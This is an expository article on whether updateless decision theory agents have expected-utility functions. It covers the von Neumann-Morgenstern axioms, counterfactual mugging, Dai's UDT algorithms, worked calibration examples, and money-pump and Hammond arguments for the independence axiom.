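# Utility functions for updateless decision theories

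## Utility functions, updating and updateless choice

In an updateless decision theory, an agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a complete plan of action, then follows that plan whatever it later observes. Most decision theories instead have the agent revise its probabilities after an observation and pick the action that then looks best. Updateless decision theories began with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, the post described the idea before anyone called it "updateless decision theory", or UDT.

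Orthodox decision theory describes a rational agent by its probabilities and its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The standard justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem rests on four axioms, and a common argument for one of them, independence, assumes that the agent updates. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that never updates has a utility function.

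### The four axioms and the theorem

An outcome describes everything the agent cares about in one way things could turn out. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The lottery $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, where $A$ and $C$ may be outcomes or lotteries. The axioms constrain how an agent ranks lotteries.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
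- Transitivity: if the agent likes $B$ at least as much as $A$, and $C$ at least as much as $B$, then it likes $C$ at least as much as $A$.
- Continuity: if $B$ sits between $A$ and $C$ in the ranking, there is some probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between $B$ and $pA + (1-p)C$.
- Independence: the agent prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when it prefers $pA + (1-p)C$ to $pB + (1-p)C$, for every $C$ and every $p$ above 0 and up to 1.

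Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. A ranking of those lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent ranks every lottery $L$ by

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $o_k$. Such a $u$ is an expected-utility function. The ranking determines it up to a positive scale and a constant: if $u$ works, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, and nothing else does.

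An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows where utility numbers come from. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok's number is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff that this person likes exactly as much as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets 3/4.

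If a ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms, the theorem shows that it can be represented by expected utility, but it gives no reason why anyone's ranking should obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness would require. Many people also reject continuity when they first meet it, because they think no chance of death is worth accepting for 10 dollars, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar bill. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* treats each axiom as a claim that needs its own defence. He mostly defends them by describing agents that break an axiom and end up paying for something they could have kept for free, and he concedes that for continuity he has only something close to such an argument.

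The theorem also doesn't show that $u$ measures how good an outcome feels. The numbers are derived from choices between lotteries, so they already reflect the agent's attitude to risk. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that argues for dropping independence, warns against reading "maximises expected utility" as "averages its subjective satisfaction over the possible worlds". An agent might have degrees of satisfaction and still rank gambles by something other than their average. The numbers don't support comparisons between people either. Two holidaymakers could share the numbers 0, 3/4 and 1 even though one dreams of Cardiff and the other thinks it the least bad option.

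The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory instead derives both a probability function and a utility function from preferences over acts, which he modelled as functions from states of the world to outcomes.

### Why independence makes preference linear in probability

Independence shapes expected utility more than any other axiom does, and its effect can be drawn when there are three outcomes. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) uses a triangle for this. Call the outcomes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, from worst to best, with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the pair $(p_1, p_3)$ fixes the whole lottery, so every lottery is a point in a triangle with $p_1$ on the horizontal axis and $p_3$ on the vertical. An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent likes equally.

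Suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries $A$ and $B$. By independence, mixing $B$ into both leaves it indifferent, so $pA + (1-p)B$ is as good as $pB + (1-p)B$, which is $B$. Every point on the segment from $A$ to $B$ is such a mixture, so the indifference line through them is straight. Independence also makes the agent indifferent between $pA + (1-p)C$ and $pB + (1-p)C$ for any third lottery $C$. The segment between these two points is shorter than the segment from $A$ to $B$ but parallel to it. Since $C$ could lie anywhere in the triangle, the indifference lines have the same slope everywhere.

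The holidays give a check. Put Amsterdam on the horizontal axis and Cardiff on the vertical. Bangkok for certain is the point $(0, 0)$, and the lottery that matches it is $(1/4, 3/4)$, so the line between them has slope 3. Replace half of each with a certain trip to Amsterdam. The points move to $(1/2, 0)$ and $(5/8, 3/8)$, and the slope is still 3. In general, lotteries with the same expected utility $k$ satisfy

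$$u(x_1)\,p_1 + u(x_2)\,(1 - p_1 - p_3) + u(x_3)\,p_3 = k,$$

which is a straight line of slope $\dfrac{u(x_2)-u(x_1)}{u(x_3)-u(x_2)}$, whatever $k$ is. For this traveller, each extra percentage point of Amsterdam needs three extra points of Cardiff to make up for it, whether Amsterdam was unlikely to begin with or nearly certain. This is what "linear in probability" means, and Machina notes that the property is equivalent to independence.

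People can easily have preferences that break it. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who prefers 1 million dollars for certain to an even chance of 3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of 3 million to a two-in-three chance of 1 million, since now they might get nothing either way. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. If $u$ of nothing is 0, the first preference requires $u(3\text{ million})$ to be less than twice $u(1\text{ million})$, and the second requires it to be more than twice, so no expected-utility function fits both. In the triangle, this person's lines are steep near certainty and flatter further out. Machina reports that experimenters have repeatedly found lines that fan out like this.

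### Numbers that order and numbers that measure

People use the word "utility" for two kinds of function. An ordinal utility function records only the order of an agent's preferences, so any relabelling that keeps the order is just as good. Averaging ordinal utilities isn't meaningful, because the result depends on which numbers we choose. Suppose one pair of prizes has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. A fair coin toss over the first pair averages 3 and one over the second averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But 5 is the highest of the four numbers, so we can change it to 10 without changing the agent's ranking of the prizes. The second gamble then averages 5 and looks better.

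In an expected-utility function, the ratios of differences between utilities also carry information. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, we can multiply by 4 and add 1 to get 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Squaring the original utilities would keep the order but put Bangkok at 9/16, wrongly implying that the agent would swap Bangkok for a 9/16 chance of Cardiff.

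If an agent's preferences violate independence but are complete, transitive and suitably continuous, a function can still represent them by assigning higher numbers to preferred lotteries. This function is not the expected value of any utility function on outcomes. A "preference functional" is any numerical ranking of lotteries or policies, whether or not it is an expectation.

### Counterfactual mugging

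A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Dai's framing, a decision algorithm receives an input string containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string. In the later version of the theory, as McAllister (2011) describes it in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the algorithm first finds the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, in a calculation that doesn't depend on any input. It then takes the input it received and returns the output that the mapping assigns to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this updateless because the agent picks the policy before it updates.

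Here, updating means conditioning on an observation and then evaluating actions only by the worlds that fit it. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior (the probabilities it held before observing anything) and follows that policy whatever it observes.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, from March 2009, is the standard case in which updating and updateless choice lead to different decisions. Omega, a completely honest being that can predict people's choices, approaches an agent and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for 100 dollars. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would pay the 100 dollars after tails. The agent knew nothing about the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

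An agent that updates ignores the heads world, because that world doesn't fit what it has seen. It is left with a choice between losing 100 dollars and losing nothing, so it refuses. The updateless agent compares "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked" by their average value before the toss, which was 4,950 dollars for paying and nothing for refusing. It therefore pays, even though it knows that tails came up and that no money is coming. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, the two have equal weight, and learning which one is actual doesn't change the weights.

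The agent can still respond to what it sees, because a policy can prescribe one action after tails and a different one after heads. But the standard by which the agent judges policies stays fixed.

The case might look like a variant of the older dispute between causal decision theory, where an agent goes by what its action would cause, and evidential decision theory, where it goes by what its action would be evidence for. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that updating is a separate matter. A causal decision theorist who updates scores an action $d$ by

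$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(D=d),\ \mathrm{Obs}=\mathrm{obs}\,],$$

where $do(D=d)$ means setting the action to $d$ from outside, without treating it as evidence of anything further back. The evidential version has plain $D=d$ in that place. Both keep the observation. The updateless calculation they give is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid do(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})\,],$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is the rule that produces the action, and the observation has gone.

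MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the difference with two transparent boxes. The first holds 1,000 dollars, and the second holds a million if and only if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box on seeing the million there. Causal and evidential agents that update take both boxes, since they can already see what is inside, while an updateless agent takes only the second. MacDermott and colleagues add that an agent using an updateless causal theory would also take only the second box, so the agent makes this choice because it doesn't update on what it sees.

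### Why an agent might want this

The obvious objection is that the updateless agent throws away 100 dollars. *Two Types of Updatelessness* concedes much of this objection, noting that the gains go to other possible selves that the agent asked to pay no longer believes in, and that whether paying has the higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated this dependence with No-mega, a being that gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If $q$ is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is worth $4{,}950(1-q)$ dollars on average and refusing is worth $10{,}000q$, so paying is the better policy only if $q$ is below about a third.

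The reply starts before the toss, when an ordinary updating agent would see the value of agreeing to pay, as the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out for both causal and evidential agents. After tails, the same agent refuses. It lacks dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later point the plan one preferred at the start. If it expected the game, it would try to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits 1,000 dollars if it fails to pay Omega 100. Even an agent that updates would then pay after tails. A commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* goes further and argues that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser should accept an offer today to rewrite itself into an agent that pays tomorrow. An updateless agent needs neither the contract nor the rewrite, because it already acts as it would have committed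 itself to act.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game without Omega that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice wants to hide a high card from Bob, who reasons well about how she plays. When she holds a low card, she is tempted to show it. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that she holds a high card when she shows nothing. To keep a high card secret, she must therefore also hide a low one, even though showing it would be better for her in that case.

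The argument from self-binding shows that an agent which foresees the game has reason to bind itself. It's less clear that the argument gives a reason to an agent that never had the chance to bind itself and has already seen tails, like the agent in Nesov's story. *Embedded Agency* also notes that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which holds when the prior already contains all the possibilities.

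### Three open questions

Machina sets out a familiar argument that connects the independence axiom to updating. Before a coin is tossed, an agent must choose between lotteries $A$ and $B$. It gets the one it chose if the coin lands heads, and lottery $C$ if it lands tails. The choice makes no difference after tails, and after heads the agent in effect faces a plain choice between $A$ and $B$, so it should choose as it would have without the coin. The last step assumes that the choice after heads should be judged by the heads branch alone. An agent that updates judges it that way anyway, but an updateless agent still gives weight to what would have happened after tails, so it needs some other reason to ignore $C$.

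An updateless agent may well have a utility function. The agent that paid Omega was maximising average dollars, which is linear in probability, so giving up updating doesn't by itself violate the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* makes the bolder claim that the most reflectively stable agents, roughly those that don't want to change how they make decisions, may be exactly the ones that violate the axiom.

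That leaves three questions. Does an updateless agent have an expected-utility function? Must it have one to count as rational? And if it has only a preference functional that isn't an expectation, what should "utility" refer to?

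## Writing down a utility function for an agent that chooses policies

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to any ranking of lotteries over outcomes, however the agent comes to face them. An updateless agent chooses among policies, and each policy, combined with the prior, produces one lottery over outcomes. So if the agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms, the agent has an expected-utility function, which we can find in the usual way. The agent then applies this function to whole policies, whereas an agent that updates would apply it again after every observation.

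### The construction

The LessWrong post *SUDT*, short for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory", gives a compact version. It starts with a set of possible worlds, a prior $P$ over them, the situations in which the agent might have to act, and the actions available in each. A situation consists of the information the agent would have in it. An outcome function $o(s,f)$ gives the outcome of following policy $f$ in world $s$. The construction then takes four steps.

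1. List the policies. With four situations and two possible actions in each, there are $2^4 = 16$ of them.
2. Find each policy's lottery. The probability that policy $f$ gives to an outcome is the total prior probability of the worlds in which $f$ leads to that outcome.
3. Calibrate $u$ as in the holiday example, by finding the lottery between the worst and best outcomes that matches each of the others.
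4. Choose the policy with the highest value of

$$V(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(o(s,f)).$$

The agent's choice of policy usually isn't enough to carry out step three. If there are only two policies, the agent's choice gives a single inequality, which many functions satisfy. The calibration questions are about hypothetical lotteries, most of which no available policy would produce. The agent has to answer them without conditioning on any observation.

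The post's main example is a harsher form of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent to choose between H, which brings about a very good future, and T, which destroys the world. If it lands tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have chosen after heads, then destroys the world if the prediction is H and brings about the very good future if it is T.

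There are two policies and two outcomes here, so calibration is trivial. The good future gets utility 1 and destruction gets 0, so $V(f)$ is the probability of the good future, which is 1/1,000 for choosing H and 999/1,000 for choosing T. Omega has just told the agent that the coin landed heads and that T will destroy the world. An agent that updates on this picks H, but the updateless agent still picks T because T has the higher $V$.

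A commenter under *SUDT* pointed out that the model seems to put every coin toss before every action, and asked what happens if Omega tosses a coin because of something the agent did. We can handle this by having each world specify how every coin Omega might toss would land. If Omega would toss one coin after the agent pays and a different coin after it refuses, there are four worlds, one for each combination of results, and the agent's policy determines which coin's result matters.

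### Dai's algorithm and its later version

Dai's original proposal uses programs in place of the possible worlds in the construction above. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the decision algorithm $S$ knows its own source code, and the physical universe is a program that calls $S$ as a subroutine. Since $S$ may not know which program the universe is, its designer gives it a list of programs to care about and a utility function $U$ over the ways they could run. When $S$ receives an input $X$, it considers each output $Y$ it could return. A component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies probabilities for how the programs would run if $S$ returned $Y$.

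McAllister writes these probabilities as $M(X,Y,E)$, where $E$ is a list of execution histories, one for each program. The expected utility of returning $Y$ is

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E),$$

and $S$ returns whichever output has the highest value. Although $X$ appears in the formula, $S$ isn't conditioning on having received it. It needs $X$ only to know which of its possible responses it is choosing. Programs in which $S$ never receives $X$ still count if the response would affect them, as it does when they contain a predictor that simulates $S$.

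In the later version, which Dai named UDT1.1, the algorithm follows the complete mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs that has the highest value of

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

Choosing the best response to each observation separately can give a different result from choosing the best policy as a whole. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then presses button 1 or button 2. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed after the other result. It pays 10 dollars if both presses are button 1, 20 dollars if both are button 2, and nothing if they differ. If the agent expects that it would press button 1 after tails, its best response to heads is button 1, and vice versa. An agent that optimises one response at a time can therefore end up with 10 dollars, whereas comparing all four policies identifies the one that pays 20.

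*UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on turning UDT into a practical algorithm, explains this through game theory. The versions of the agent in different situations are like players who share one utility function. They can still get stuck in an equilibrium where no player gains by changing its move alone but all would gain by changing together. In a comment on the post, Dai quotes his own account of why he revised the theory. He had assumed that because the algorithm accounts for logical correlations between its instances, choosing the best output for each input would also produce the best overall mapping, but he then found an apparent counterexample.

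The formula for UDT1.1 reduces to $V(f)$ under two conditions. First, $U$ has to be a sum over programs in which each program's history contributes $P(s)\,u$. Dai also allows functions on the whole list of histories that don't split into such a sum. Second, the agent has to know exactly how each program would run under each policy. $M$ then gives probability 1 to a single list of histories, and the formula becomes the sum in step four.

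An agent can have a well-defined $V$ and still be unable to find its best policy. *UDT1.01* estimates that with $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $n$ time steps there are around $|A|^{|O|^n}$ policies. With two actions, two possible observations at each step and five steps, the agent might have to act after any of 31 different histories, so there are $2^{31}$ policies, or more than two billion. A sixth step raises this to $2^{63}$, or about nine billion billion. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy we can describe an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all the others. *UDT1.01* also criticizes UDT1.1 for taking a vast amount of information about the environment as given without explaining where it came from. In the notation used here, that information is in $P$ and $o$.

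### Calibrating the counterfactual mugging

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with 100 dollars. He has Omega ask for the money after heads, whereas in Nesov's version it asks after tails. If the coin lands heads and $S$ answers "give $100", the balance falls to zero. If it lands tails, the program predicts what $S$ would have answered after heads, and adds 10,000 dollars if the prediction is that $S$ would have paid. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

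| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pay if asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dai assumes that utility equals the balance, in which case paying is clearly better. We can do without that assumption by calibrating. Set $u(0)=0$ and $u(10{,}100)=1$, and let $p$ be the chance of 10,100 dollars (with nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as 100 dollars for certain. Then $u(100)=p$, and

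$$V(\text{pay}) = \tfrac12, \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = p.$$

The agent pays exactly when $p$ is below 1/2. An agent whose utility is linear in money pays, because its $p$ is 100/10,100, or about 0.01. An agent whose utility is the square root of its balance also pays, because its $p$ is $10/\sqrt{10{,}100}$, or about 0.1.

An agent with logarithmic utility refuses. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize after tails can make up for an even chance of being left with nothing. Strictly speaking, this agent breaks the continuity axiom and can't be calibrated at all, since it wouldn't accept any risk of a zero balance in place of a certain 100 dollars. We can repair this by using $\log(1+w)$, where $w$ is the balance. Then

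$$p = \frac{\log 101}{\log 10{,}101} \approx 0.5005,$$

and the agent still refuses, though only just.

The refusal depends on the starting balance. With plain logarithmic utility and a starting balance of $w$ (at least 100 dollars), the agent pays when $(w-100)(w+10{,}000)$ is greater than $w^2$, which means $w$ is above about 101.01. An agent that started with 102 dollars would pay. The one with 100 dollars refuses because paying could leave it with nothing, and it would have turned down the same gamble before the toss. An agent that updates refuses whatever its starting balance, as long as it prefers more money to less. So we can't tell from a refusal alone whether an agent updates.

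Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor either. Dai requires only that deciding to pay makes a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin". Call that margin $d$, the difference that the agent's policy makes to the probability of receiving the 10,000 dollars after tails. Paying costs $p$ in utility after heads and gains $d(1-p)$ on average after tails, so the agent pays when

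$$p < \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

For the linear agent, $d$ has to be more than one percentage point, and for the square-root agent it has to be more than about 11. If the predictor is equally reliable about payers and refusers, it has to be right more than 50.5% of the time in the first case and about 55.5% in the second.

### Does paying break independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that updateless agents violate independence because their choice in one branch depends on what happens in the other.

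The agent in the mugging seems to violate independence. It prefers 100 dollars to nothing. Let $C$ be whatever happens after tails. By independence, the agent should also prefer a 50/50 mixture of 100 dollars and $C$ to a 50/50 mixture of nothing and $C$. But it pays, so it appears to prefer the second mixture.

The trouble is that $C$ stands for two different things. If the agent refuses, it ends up with 100 dollars after tails, and if it pays, it ends up with 10,100. The lotteries it is actually comparing are

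$$\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(10{,}100) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(100)+\tfrac12(100).$$

They have no common component, so independence doesn't require the agent to prefer the second one.

To test the axiom, we have to change the game so that the tails branch really is the same under both policies. Suppose Omega pays 10,000 dollars after tails regardless of its prediction. Then

$$V(\text{refuse})-V(\text{pay}) = \tfrac12\,[u(100)-u(0)],$$

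which is positive. The updateless agent now keeps its money, as independence requires, and it would do the same if we replaced the 10,100 dollars with any other outcome.

More generally, if two policies $f$ and $g$ lead to the same outcome in some worlds, the terms for those worlds cancel in $V(f)-V(g)$, so the shared outcomes don't affect the comparison. In the original mugging, the two policies lead to different outcomes in both worlds, so no terms cancel.

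Paying after heads need not violate independence. It looks like a violation if we treat an action's immediate payoff as its outcome, because the agent then seems to choose 0 dollars over 100, and no increasing function of the money left after heads can represent that choice. But paying also changes what happens after tails, and $V$ includes that effect because it applies to the whole policy. The essay is right that the agent's ranking of actions in one branch depends on the other branch, but independence constrains its ranking of lotteries, which can stay the same throughout.

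This means that an agent's decision to pay Omega isn't evidence that it lacks an expected-utility function. It doesn't show that updateless agents have to satisfy independence, since $V$ satisfies it because the construction assumed the axioms.

### When updating gives the same answer

In many ordinary problems, an agent that maximises $V$ behaves just like one that updates. Suppose the agent makes one observation in each world, and write $x(s)$ for the observation it makes in world $s$. Suppose also that its policy can't change which observation this is, and that the outcome in $s$ depends only on the action it takes there. Then $o(s,f)=g(s,f(x(s)))$ for some function $g$, and we can group the worlds by observation:

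$$V(f)=\sum_x\;\sum_{s:\,x(s)=x}P(s)\,u\big(g(s,f(x))\big).$$

Each inner sum involves only one of the policy's actions, $f(x)$. To find the best policy, the agent can therefore choose the best action for each observation separately. For an observation with positive probability $P(x)$, the inner sum for action $a$ equals

$$P(x)\sum_{s:\,x(s)=x}P(s\mid x)\,u(g(s,a)).$$

Apart from the factor $P(x)$, this is the expected utility of $a$ after conditioning on $x$. The factor is the same for every action, so it can't affect which one is best. The agent that updates and the agent that doesn't will choose the same action, or will be indifferent among the same ones.

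Dai gives an example with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm states a probability that the next ball will be red. It scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and tries to maximise its average total score. The algorithm acts ten times in each world, but the total is a sum with one term for each draw, so the same grouping works for each history of draws. If a fraction $r$ of the remaining balls are red, the best prediction $q$ maximises

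$$r\log q+(1-r)\log(1-q),$$

and the maximum is at $q=r$. In Dai's sample run, the algorithm starts at 1/2, moves to 4/9 after a red ball, and then to 3/8 after a second one. These are the probabilities that Bayesian updating gives, though the algorithm never updated. It only looked for the function from histories to predictions with the best average score. Dai notes that the algorithm can safely ignore programs that its response to the current input doesn't affect, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

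The match can fail because the outcome in one world depends on what the agent would do in another. In Dai's version of the mugging, the action prescribed after heads appears in both terms of $V$. An agent that updates on heads keeps the term with the 100-dollar cost and drops the one with the 10,000-dollar prize.

The policy can also change what the agent observes. *UDT1.01* describes XOR Blackmail, a problem in which a house has a 1% chance of termites, and repairs would cost 10,000 dollars. Omega sends a letter asking for 100 dollars only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. So an agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter only when there are no termites, and one whose policy is to refuse gets it only when there are. Paying doesn't prevent termites, so the agent that pays loses 199 dollars on average (100 for the termites and 99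 for the letters), while the one that refuses loses 100. We can't sort these worlds by observation before choosing a policy, because the observation in each world depends on the policy. But we can still calculate $V$, since the chance of termites is 1% under either policy.

Even when no branch affects any other, an updateless agent can choose differently from one that updates if it doesn't rank policies by expected utility. The person described earlier prefers 1 million dollars for certain to an even chance of 3 million, but prefers the gamble when a one-in-three chance of nothing is mixed into both options. Suppose they face that one-in-three chance first, and choose only if they get through. Before anything happens, they prefer the policy of gambling on the 3 million, but if they update on having got through, they prefer the certain million. The outcome in each world depends only on what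 they do there, but no expected-utility function represents their preferences. An updateless version of this person would have to rank policies with some other preference functional.

In the mugging, by contrast, the agent can have an ordinary utility function, so we can't infer whether $u$ exists from the agent's disagreement with an updating agent.

Changing an updateless agent's utilities can also make it imitate updating. A commenter under *SUDT* suggested that the agent might not care about outcomes in worlds it knows it isn't in. The author interpreted this as giving the same constant utility to every outcome in which the version of the agent making the decision has no conscious experience. In counterfactual mugging, that makes the tails term the same for both policies, so the agent decides as if it had updated. The author doubts that this works as a general account of updating, because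 in some problems the agent's decision determines whether it is conscious at all. Its choice then depends on the size of the constant, which corresponds to nothing in the updating procedure.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

So far, the probabilities have mostly concerned which world is actual. Dai's algorithm also has to deal with mathematical uncertainty, because it may not be able to work out everything that follows from its own choice. In the mugging program, the code for Omega's prediction either returns "give $100" or it doesn't, and with enough computing power the algorithm could find out which. Without that power, it might be 90% confident that the code would return this answer if its policy were to pay. Its value for paying would then be

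$$\tfrac12u(0)+\tfrac12\,[0.9\,u(10{,}100)+0.1\,u(100)].$$

The 1/2 is the chance of a coin landing a certain way, and the 0.9 is a degree of confidence about what a piece of code computes. The formula treats them as the same kind of number. Dai acknowledged in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that the algorithm assumes expected-utility maximisation is the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. He called the assumption a "temporary placeholder" until someone solved the problem.

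In March 2026, Dai returned to the point in a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, explaining that UDT came partly from asking what happens if an agent gives up independence. In 2009, he had argued that the axiom fails for indexical uncertainty, uncertainty about who, where or when one is within a world. Nesov replied that the problem extends to more general kinds of uncertainty, and Dai wrote up UDT two months later with that discussion in mind. He kept expected utility for mathematical uncertainty because he had nothing to replace it with, and as far as he knows, the problem is still open.

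## Arguments for independence that assume updating

The construction of $V$ assumed the independence axiom. The best-known arguments for the axiom have the agent choose after a coin toss and assume that it updates on the result, so they may not apply to an updateless agent.

### Paying a penny each way

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. There are two choices to make, each between two lotteries:

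- 1A gives 1 million dollars for certain, and 1B gives a 90% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing.
- 2A gives a 50% chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, and 2B gives a 45% chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and 2B to 2A. As in the earlier example with prizes of 1 and 3 million dollars, the second pair is the first with an extra chance of nothing mixed in (here 50%), so no expected-utility function fits both preferences.

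Suppose someone who knows these preferences shows the agent a switch with two settings, A and B, that starts at A. In a minute they will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch.

1. Before the toss, the agent is in effect holding 2A. It prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. The coin lands tails.
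3. The agent is now holding 1B. It prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

The agent has paid two cents and the switch is back in its original position. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have lost one cent. Either way, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

The argument depends on the agent having, in Yudkowsky's words, "observed the coin and updated on its state" between the two payments. The agent still ranks lotteries the same way, but it is now comparing a different pair. Both lotteries included a 50% chance of nothing before the toss, and the agent drops that branch when it updates.

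An updateless agent with the same ranking still includes the heads branch when it compares policies. Leaving the switch at A gives it 2A. Moving the switch to B and leaving it there gives 2B less a penny. Moving it there and back gives 2A less one or two pennies. The agent ranks the second policy highest, so it pays the first penny to get something it wants and refuses to pay the second.

Yudkowsky draws the general lesson from the pump that if expected utility can't represent an agent's behaviour, the behaviour ought to correspond to a dominated strategy, one that does strictly worse than some other available strategy. He adds in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that such a theorem should exist, not proofs. The philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes this claim and others like it in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), where he rejects them.

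### Hammond's theorem

Peter Hammond gave the argument a general form in 1988. In his two-stage tree, which has the same shape as the coin toss in Machina's argument, with probability $p$ the agent must choose between $A$ and $B$, and otherwise it gets $C$. The agent satisfies two conditions. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that it carries out the plan it preferred at the start. The second is separability, which means that it chooses at each point based only on what can still happen from there. Hammond called the second condition "consequentialism", but "separability" is clearer because "consequentialism" has another meaning in ethics.

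Suppose the agent prefers $A$ to $B$.

1. If it reaches the choice, $C$ is no longer possible. By separability, it chooses as it would if $A$ and $B$ were all there had ever been, so it picks $A$.
2. At the start, the plan of picking $A$ amounts to the lottery $pA+(1-p)C$, and the plan of picking $B$ amounts to $pB+(1-p)C$.
3. If the agent had preferred the second lottery at the start, dynamic consistency would have made it pick $B$. It picks $A$, so it can't have preferred the second lottery.

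This is slightly weaker than independence, because it rules out a preference for $pB+(1-p)C$ but not indifference between the two mixtures. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a theory that satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak form of independence but isn't expected utility. It has good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes, and a lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. An agent that follows this theory prefers a good outcome to a neutral one. But if we mix each of them half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero, so the agent is indifferent between them.

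To rule out indifference between $pA+(1-p)C$ and $pB+(1-p)C$, Gustafsson replaces $A$ with a slightly worse prize, $A^-$, that the agent still prefers to $B$. Then $pA^-+(1-p)C$ is worse than $pA+(1-p)C$, because it has a worse prize at the same odds. If the agent was indifferent between the original mixtures, it must prefer $pB+(1-p)C$ to $pA^-+(1-p)C$, even though it prefers $A^-$ to $B$. The tree already ruled out this combination of preferences. A similar step gives the other direction of the axiom, and completeness rules out the case where the agent can't compare the mixtures.

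So with completeness, transitivity and some modest assumptions about slightly worse prizes,

$$\text{separability} + \text{dynamic consistency} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{independence}.$$

An agent that breaks independence must therefore lack separability or dynamic consistency, but it needn't lack both. This is the central point of *On The Independence Axiom*. The agent loses money in the switch game because it abandons its plan halfway through. An agent that gave up separability but kept dynamic consistency could break independence without paying twice.

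The implication doesn't run backwards, though. If an agent lacks separability, nothing follows about whether it satisfies independence. The agent that pays Omega lacks it, and yet can rank all lotteries by expected utility. Nor does an agent have to give up either condition in Hammond's tree. For an expected-utility agent that updates, the two plans differ by

$$p\,[EU(A)-EU(B)],$$

which has the same sign as the difference it will see when it reaches the choice. It has no reason to change its mind. Rejecting separability takes away one argument for independence, and it remains possible that the axiom is true for some other reason.

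### Agents that see the pump coming

An agent that knew the rules of Yudkowsky's game would realise that it was going to move the switch back after tails, so it would not pay the first penny. Decision theorists call it sophisticated choice when an agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. *On The Independence Axiom* originally presented sophisticated choice as a second way to break independence safely.

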